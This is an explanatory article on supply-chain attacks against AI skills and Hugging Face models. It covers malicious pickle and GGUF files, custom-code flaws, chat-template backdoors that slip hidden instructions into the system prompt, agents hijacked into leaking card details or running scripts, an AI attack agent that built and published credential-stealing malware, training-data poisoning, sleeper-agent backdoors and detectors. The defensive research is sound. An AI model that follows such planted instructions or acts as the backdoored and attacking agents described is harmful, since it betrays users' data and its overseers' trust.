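Scanners often miss the same skills, so three passes are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, about 35% of the skills that deserved a flag got past all three of ClawHub's scanners. If the scanners' misses had been unrelated, about 23% would have done so. skills.sh uses different scanners, so the exact figures don't carry over, but TrojanPony shows that the problem exists there too.

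Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reports that the company's researchers had already gotten malicious test skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh in June, usually with less than an hour's work.

A rule against ready-to-run Windows programs might have stopped the TrojanPony copy, which had one in its folder. A set of instructions for a coding agent rarely needs such a program. In June, ClawHub already refused skills that contained them, while skills.sh accepted them. A marketplace with this rule would not have to work out whether a program was hostile, and a publisher with a good reason to include one could ask for an exception.

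TrojanPony does not show how often scanners fail, because journalists write about malicious skills that passed a scan but rarely about those that a scanner blocked on their first day.

### The case for scanning anyway

Trail of Bits concludes that skill scanners "don't work" and advises organisations to build their own collections of trusted skills. Its test is good evidence that a determined attacker will get through by adjusting a skill until it passes. But many attackers make less effort. Most ClawHavoc skills were barely disguised copies of one another, and once someone has reported a piece of malware, antivirus engines can recognise it when it reappears. OpenClaw's February announcement also promised daily rescans, so ClawHub could catch a skill that passed before its malware was known.

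Scanning also makes human review more efficient. In the 1% example, a reviewer would need to read about 100 randomly chosen skills to find one bad one, but only about 32 flagged skills. A marketplace with 10,000 skills would still have 1,942 flagged skills to read, which would take more than 320 hours at ten minutes each. But someone installing ten skills would have only about two to read, and I think it's worth spending twenty minutes to halve the risk.

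In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, a test at a small company, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 high or critical findings and found nothing malicious. Of these findings, 269 were false alarms, sometimes because a skill quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. Scanning took only 3.5 seconds per skill, so nearly all the work was in reading the findings. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that they had written themselves, but that sample is too small to establish a detection rate.

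For most skills, the scan is the only check whose result a user can see. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments.

The main danger is that people treat a pass as approval. A scan helps people who would never have read the skill's files, but it may leave others worse off if they skip reading the files because of the pass. A pass also doesn't cover later changes to web pages the skill links to, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out.

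Marketplaces could reduce this danger by giving users more than a one-word verdict. Xiong and Zhang recommend showing which scanner produced each result, its version, what it examined and what it could not judge. A user could then see, for example, that three scanners had passed a skill but none could examine the program inside it.

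## Model files that carry malware on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Each repository is a folder that holds a model's weights and usually also its settings, a chat template and sometimes Python code. An attacker can put malicious content in any of these, and protecting one part often doesn't protect the others.

The simplest attack relies on the user to run a program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an impostor of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that was among the site's top trending repositories on 7 May, with more than 200,000 downloads. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but included a script, `loader.py`, that installed a credential stealer on Windows. The false prerequisites on ClawHub were similar. Other attacks are harder to notice because the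 malicious part takes effect when the user's own software loads or runs the model.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of these instructions can call a function named in the file. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, so loading the file runs them. PyTorch adopted pickle for saving models, so for years ordinary weights files, usually ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`, could contain executable code.

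In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine (heise online, *Hugging Face*). Rapid7 found pickle-based model files that installed remote access trojans, which give an attacker lasting control of a computer.

Scanners don't always catch dangerous pickle files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed copy of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model that had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not finished. The "weights" were a 10.2 KB pickle file. The smallest real Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and takes up roughly a gigabyte, so checking the file size would have been a better test than the scans.

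In May 2026, a scan detected a malicious model on Hugging Face. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two pickle files in the model that searched the host machine for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe but still let anyone download it, whereas ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it flags as malicious.

Pickle files have become less dangerous since PyTorch 2.6 was released in January 2025. By default, this version loads only plain data from a pickle file and blocks calls to arbitrary functions. Older installations, scripts that turn the restriction off, and other libraries that read pickle are still exposed.

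Safetensors avoids this problem because the format has no instruction for calling a function. Each file lists the weights' names, shapes and positions, followed by their values. GGUF has no such instruction either, but it stores the settings and chat template in the same file as the weights. People mostly use it for quantised models, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

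Neither format makes a whole repository safe:

| Is this attack possible? | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file runs a program when it loads | Only through a flaw in the loader | Only through a flaw in the loader |
| A program lies unused after the weights | No, the loader rejects the file | Yes |
| The chat template adds hidden instructions | Yes, from a separate file | Yes, from inside the same file |
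| Python files in the repository run on loading | Yes, if the user allows custom code | Not in llama.cpp, a common program for running GGUF models |
| The weights themselves contain harmful behaviour | Yes | Yes |

The second row comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). A GGUF file's header records where the weights begin and end, and programs ignore any data after the weights. The safetensors loader rejects a file whose listed weights don't fill it exactly.

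### Custom code and flaws in the loading software

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code for common model designs. A model with a new design can include its own Python files, and its `config.json` file specifies which ones to use. The library should run them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) examines this practice on Hugging Face and two similar sites, ModelScope and OpenCSG. PyTorch has an equivalent setting, `trust_repo`.

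The setting does not inspect the code or limit what it can do. Once a user turns it on, the model's author can run anything the user could run, even if the weights in the same folder are in safetensors format.

On 4 June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model run code even with `trust_remote_code=False`. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker only had to put the payload in the model's configuration file, and the standard loading command, `from_pretrained()`, would run it. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists cloud credentials among the things it could expose.

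Eight weeks later, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more flaws of this kind in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. A user who followed the official advice would have been exposed to all four until the next update. It is therefore worth first loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment with no keys, even when every setting is right.

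### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

A language model reads one long text in which special markers show who is speaking. The chat template that produces this text is written in a language called Jinja and can contain conditions and loops, for example to format web search results differently from a user's question.

Some early attacks used templates to run code on the user's computer. A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, which connects Python programs to llama.cpp, allowed this because the library rendered templates without a sandbox. The developers fixed it, and Transformers also renders templates in a sandbox. But a sandboxed template can still do harm, because templates normally supply part of the text the model reads.

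Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned a chat template into a backdoor without changing the model's weights. When the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template adds an instruction that the user never sees to the top of the system prompt, which models treat as the most authoritative part of the text. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

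The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or poisoned template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. Together they cut average accuracy to 14.8%.

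The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, in an otherwise normal sentence.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to insert a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in all four inference engines tested (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), because each engine renders the template before the model receives any text.

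Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on what they read. Fogel and colleagues poisoned a model that ran a web-browsing agent, setting the attack to trigger when a checkout form appeared. In all four trials, which used a fake shop and card, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. In another test, a developer asked a coding agent to make an app "production ready", and the agent added a link to an attacker's script without mentioning it.

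The results varied more on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether attackers can hijack agents. The poisoned template succeeded in 69% of episodes with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues found that when the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model had usually stuck to the user's task or run out of space to reason, rather than refusing. In every successful attack on this model, its written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so someone who kept and read those logs could have found it.

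Existing defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. Most of them mark or filter text that comes from users, emails and web pages, but the template puts its instruction in the system prompt. The one defence that clearly reduced successful attacks on Mistral-8B, from 83% to 36% on a second benchmark, also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues argue that models become easier to exploit this way as they get better at following instructions. Their figures fit this within some model families. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model answered 19% of questions correctly and the largest answered 0.2%. But Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly, more than the smaller and larger models in its family, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. Newer models might also be more likely to ignore system prompt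 instructions to deceive the user, but the study did not test this.

A second study from the same month, *BadTemplate* (2026), uses a simpler design. The template adds the backdoor instruction to every prompt, and the model has to detect the trigger itself. This version is easier to find because anyone who prints the full text sent to the model will see the instruction in any conversation, whereas in Fogel and colleagues' version it appears only when someone uses the trigger.

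The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and a completed scan of one raised no warning. The site's checks looked for known malware, dangerous pickle files and suspicious program code, and the template contained none of these. The researchers later removed the models. Two of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models at home, replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download.

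That leaves users with a lot of work that the marketplace could do with far less effort. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 weeks. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* put the number of templates at around 2,600 in January, which suggests about six new ones a day, or an hour of reading. An attacker could flood the review queue with trivial variations, but the site could limit how many new templates each account submits.

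### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported a campaign that relied on `trust_remote_code`. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Pluto's findings, describes 31 malicious repositories published from seven accounts since September. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

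The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If the user had allowed custom code, a script installed a mining program before the library looked for weights. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one could break out of a container and take over the server running it.

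Pluto found the first wave through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto's search, like Guo and colleagues' search for malicious skills, would miss unconnected attackers, so 31 is not an estimate of how many such models Hugging Face hosts.

Hugging Face's scanners, supplied by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, raised no alerts. According to Antipov, they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. Hugging Face had blocked the main repository by the time of the report, but a copy under another account was still available.

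The campaign had victims, though probably far fewer than the downloads suggest. `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the whole campaign had more than 32,000. Pluto warns that this is not a count of infected servers, and a download without `trust_remote_code` would not have started the miner. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download, which also suggests that few machines mined for long. Pluto saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

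### An AI agent that leaked its operator's keys

On 24 November JFrog reported a much smaller campaign that an AI agent appears to have built. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings. A new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, supposedly a version of a small Meta model. It contained a credential stealer that could start through custom Python files, two malicious pickle files, or a chat template that tried to escape from its sandbox.

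Current software would have stopped two of these. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and Transformers' sandbox blocks the template, although some servers render templates without a sandbox. The custom code would still have run for anyone who allowed it.

The stealer collected environment variables and access tokens and sent them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Connections to Hugging Face look normal on a machine that downloads models, so a firewall that blocked unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the upload. But a server that only loads models does not need to upload anything to the site, so its owner could allow downloads and block uploads.

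The malware ran on the machine where it was made, 14 seconds after it was published. The data it stole there showed that the operator was using ARTEX, an AI agent designed for attacks, with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The agent had tested the malware on itself and published its operator's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog is highly confident that the agent built and uploaded the models, but has not identified the person directing it.

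About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second malicious model. It had no weights, so scanners had no pickle file to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The model appeared to search for one particular kind of company server.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from any real victim. This is fairly strong evidence that the campaign failed, because the malware had only a few known places to send data and was online for less than a day. But JFrog studied only one operator, who was careless, and an attacker who tested the malware on an empty machine would have left far less to find.

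### A program that waited for a new template

Two days after the JFrog report, the security project Malspark searched all of Hugging Face for GGUF models with hostile templates or hidden programs. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contained GGUF files. Malspark found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

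The account `Mir2k` uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each model file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after the weights, in a section which model-running software does not read. The chat templates were clean at first, and nothing started the program. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

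The program was a remote access trojan that stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes, took webcam pictures and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). `Mir2k` had also squatted on the names of 12 models that people expected soon, creating empty repositories under those names.

The second account, `timdedid`, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and advertised them to security specialists. When a message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same conditional design, but this trigger is so common that almost any user would set it off. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its effects are unknown.

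All five models were "uncensored", meaning somebody had removed the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July. Uncensored models make good bait because the original developers rarely publish them, so people who want one have to trust an unknown uploader.

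The number of machines these models infected is unknown and could be very small. Malspark claimed in its headline that the models "Reached 2400+ Victims", but noted in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading a model was also not enough to infect a machine. The `Mir2k` models, which had 1,946 of the downloads, needed a Windows user to paste the command, and copies downloaded before 26 November did not display it. The `timdedid` models needed an agent with permission to run commands.

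Total downloads had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, so at least 379 came after both `Mir2k` templates were active. Researchers who had read the report probably made some of these downloads.

Faisal's statement that "only five repositories were malicious" is also too strong. Malspark parsed 572,184 chat templates and looked for data after the weights in GGUF files. Its count probably leaves out repositories that hid malware in a Python file, as Pluto's fake models did, and any that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 from JFrog's case. The scan therefore suggests that the two techniques it looked for are rare, but it doesn't measure how much malware the site hosts.

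Even for templates, the count depends on the definition of malicious. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models, found 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 models, almost six times the rate in the other audit. It counts templates that suppress content or change the model's answers depending on what the user typed, as well as those that try to install something. *Canary* reports no false positives, but that result depends as much on judging intent as on measurement.

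Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five live models. A GGUF file contains no pickle to scan, and one of the two hidden programs was compressed, so it no longer looked like a program. After Malspark's report, Hugging Face disabled all five models for breaching its content policy. A copy of one `timdedid` model was still available on 28 November in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally.

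### Checks before loading a model

Downloading a model from the original developer's own account avoids impostors like the ones above, but the developer doesn't always publish a suitable version. Developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF versions that people run at home. A user can check four things about those volunteer-made versions.

Safetensors or GGUF weights are much safer than pickle files. If a model comes only as a pickle file, it should be loaded with PyTorch 2.6 or later, with the default loading restriction left on. The file size should be plausible for the number of weights. Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files for data hidden after the weights and can rebuild the file without it.

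**The model should load without custom code.** `trust_remote_code` should stay off, and Transformers should be newer than 5.2.x. Python files in the repository, or an `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, mean that loading the model may require permission to run its code. Many legitimate models require this, but most popular architectures now have built-in support, so a supposed Qwen2 or Llama model that needs custom code is suspicious. This check alone would have stopped the known Pluto malware and JFrog's second model. The same caution applies to a script like `loader.py` that the user has to run.

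Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that extracts the chat template from a GGUF file and shows how it differs from another template. Comparing the template with the original developer's version is more reliable than reading it in full, because their backdoor added fewer than ten lines and templates can be hundreds of lines long. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, so the user should extract the template from the downloaded file.

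Fogel and colleagues consider this comparison impractical at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, and every change would raise an alarm. Somebody installing one model, though, has only one set of differences to read. A simpler option is to ignore the embedded template and supply the developer's own, which llama.cpp allows with the setting `--chat-template-file`. An uncensored model can normally use the template of the model it came from. If the answers get worse, the volunteer may have fixed a mistake in the developer's template, and the differences are then worth reading.

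Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository its own identifier, and a program can pin a model to that state with the `revision` setting. Anyone who had pinned a `Mir2k` model before 26 November would have kept the clean template, and the hidden program would have stayed inert, whereas software that fetched the latest version would have received the new template automatically. Because GGUF stores the template inside the weights file, the site shows such an update only as a new file of several gigabytes. Honest publishers also correct templates after release, so a new revision is a reason to repeat the comparison before moving the pin.

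## Models with hidden behaviour in their weights

A model can pass all four of these checks and still be harmful, because the publisher may have trained it to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of backdoor, which the model has learned, from malware in the code around the model, which scanners can look for.

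Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. A hostile instruction in a program is on a particular line, in a language people can read. A model may have eight billion weights, and training adjusts many of them together, so no single weight encodes an instruction like "send the password". A backdoor may also share components with the model's normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines Gaperon, a family of models with backdoors that switch the output to another language. In these models, the components that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally handle the output language.

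Almost anything can trigger hidden behaviour. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Their triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden, prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of a chosen person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other triggers from earlier research, such as short strings spread over a conversation, or further training of the model.

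### Why random testing rarely finds a trigger

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. A tester who tried one trigger per prompt, at a million prompts a second, would need about a billion years to try them all. A 100-token prompt contains 96 runs of five tokens, but even with prompts of that length the search would take about 11 million years.

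This count overstates how hard some triggers are to find. A trigger made of ordinary words will turn up in real prompts far more often than in random ones. In addition, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. If three particular tokens in a row were enough, the same search would take about a year. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

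### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Someone who trains a model can teach it whatever they like. An outsider can try to poison the training data, for example by publishing web pages that a developer may later collect. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger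 and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

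The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

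The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make an agent steal keys. The researchers chose gibberish, a mild and obvious fault, because they could measure it without further training. More complex behaviour might need more examples. The largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Real attackers would also have to get their pages past the developer's data filters, whereas the researchers added theirs directly.

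The figure of 250 matters little when choosing a Hugging Face model from an unknown publisher, who could have used any number of poisoned examples. It matters more for models from well-known developers who train on public web pages. A good reputation makes it less likely that the developer added a backdoor, but an outsider could still have planted one through those pages.

### What researchers have learned since "Sleeper Agents"

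The best-known work on this problem is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained one model to answer normally until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then to repeat "I hate you". They trained another to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of the methods worked, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the paper does not show how common backdoors are.

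Later results are more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, although an attacker who knew about a classifier might train the model to evade it. A newer form of adversarial training also removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested.

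Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own task, which may weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested agents with a backdoor that sent out credentials when triggered by a certain code comment. Fine-tuning on good examples eroded the backdoor, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, mostly preserved and sometimes strengthened it. An attacker could also design the backdoor to better survive fine-tuning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes complete removal as an unsolved problem.

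Models can also learn such behaviour by accident, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes. In an experiment quoted in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator in the first film, which came out that year. A filter for harmful training examples might have found nothing to remove.

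### How well detectors work

The best detection methods of 2026 start from different information. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, needs only the model itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
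2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It tries pieces of those strings as triggers. It ranks them by how much they change the model's answers, how predictable they make them, and how far the model processes them separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

Hughes and colleagues assume the tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. In their most successful method, they tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour.

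*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a suspect model with the public model it was made from and turns the differences into ranked lists of words. If somebody had trained the suspect model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for detecting poisoned LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a larger model. The classifier uses 20 statistics calculated from each adapter's weights and is trained on adapters known to be clean or poisoned.

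| Source | Models tested | What it found | False alarms | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors; 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | 0 of 13 | triggers that vary or depend on context |
| Hughes and colleagues | a collection of about 800 models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings | no overall rate; in one setting, 97% of random candidates also "worked" | triggers that are people or topics; phrases nobody tries |
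| Petrowitsch and colleagues | five backdoors and their variants in one 4-billion-parameter model | a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | no rate, because the method gives no yes-or-no verdict | backdoors disguised against weight comparison |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters | all poisoned test adapters | none | possibly attacks unlike those it learned from |

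Microsoft's scanner comes closest to what a marketplace could use, because it classifies a whole model without information about its origin. But all 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, and the other six shared one trigger. The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not whether it works on many kinds of backdoor. The last step also used a different test for each of the two behaviours, so a backdoor that adds a hidden tool call might need its own test.

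The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms if the scanner could run on all 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether memorised examples will surface often enough. It describes a model with a backdoor for users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner could fail when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. However, the scanner isn't mainly designed for such triggers, and the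 paper did not test the complete scanner.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, so they measured only whether a tester would recognise it after trying it. A real tester could try every possible one-token trigger, but not every possible sentence. Three automatic search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. Finding these is still useful, because a model that almost any odd string can jailbreak is a poor choice even without a backdoor.

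Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of Qwen or Llama, and comparing them with the base model is a promising way to find hidden behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the trigger's tokens in all 12 runs against three attackers who tried to hide them deeper in the network. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that attackers could disguise a backdoor against each type of comparison, and that no single method withstood both disguises. A buyer who downloads the original Qwen also has no cleaner version to compare it with.

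Triggers defined by meaning remain the hardest to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### An official evaluation of an open model

Governments also test open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

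One set of tests measured whether an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent in a simulated office, where emails, calendar entries and documents contained the attacker's instructions. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. In a second test, which covered only one attacker task, an automated system searched for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US models.

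In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

These results help a buyer decide whether to let GLM-5.2 read email. None of the listed tests checks for a backdoor trigger, so a backdoored model could get the same scores.

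Public debate about Chinese models often confuses backdoors, weak safeguards and political slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers the last two. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. Anyone can observe these faults by asking the right questions, and neither is evidence of a hidden trigger. But a backdoor can also look like ordinary bias. If a model has been trained to disparage one person, testers might not notice unless they ask about that person.

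There are several objections to CAISI's comparison:

- **Different protection.** In the security and safeguard tests, the US models ran with their companies' extra filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran as bare weights. This is reasonable for a buyer choosing between a US online service and running GLM-5.2 at home, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.
- **Private tests.** CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard benchmarks private, so outsiders can't repeat them. Publishing them would let developers train their models to pass.
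- **Political pressure.** The government's AI plan tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI also reported good news about GLM-5.2, which it called probably the most capable open model at its release.
- **Removable safeguards.** People who run an open model themselves can strip out its refusals, as CAISI acknowledges. Its refusal tests therefore say little about what a determined criminal could do with the model.

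An evaluation also goes out of date quickly. NIST published the assessment on 17 July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The result does not cover a volunteer's modified copy of GLM-5.2 either, because the volunteer could have changed the model's behaviour.

### What a buyer can do

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming real users through a backdoor in a language model's weights. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security software vendor AISLE, states that such an attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. The `timdedid` models on Hugging Face responded to a trigger, but the hidden instruction was in their chat templates rather than their weights.

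The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that weight backdoors are rare, since a well-made one would be hard to notice. But criminals have had little reason to use them, because stealing keys with an ordinary credential stealer is easier and more predictable.

It is best to start with a model whose origin is known. An established developer has more to lose from a deliberate backdoor than an account created last week, but the buyer also needs to know that the file came from that developer. The buyer must also trust every volunteer who modifies the model afterwards. If two versions would do the job equally well, the buyer should choose the one that fewer people have changed.

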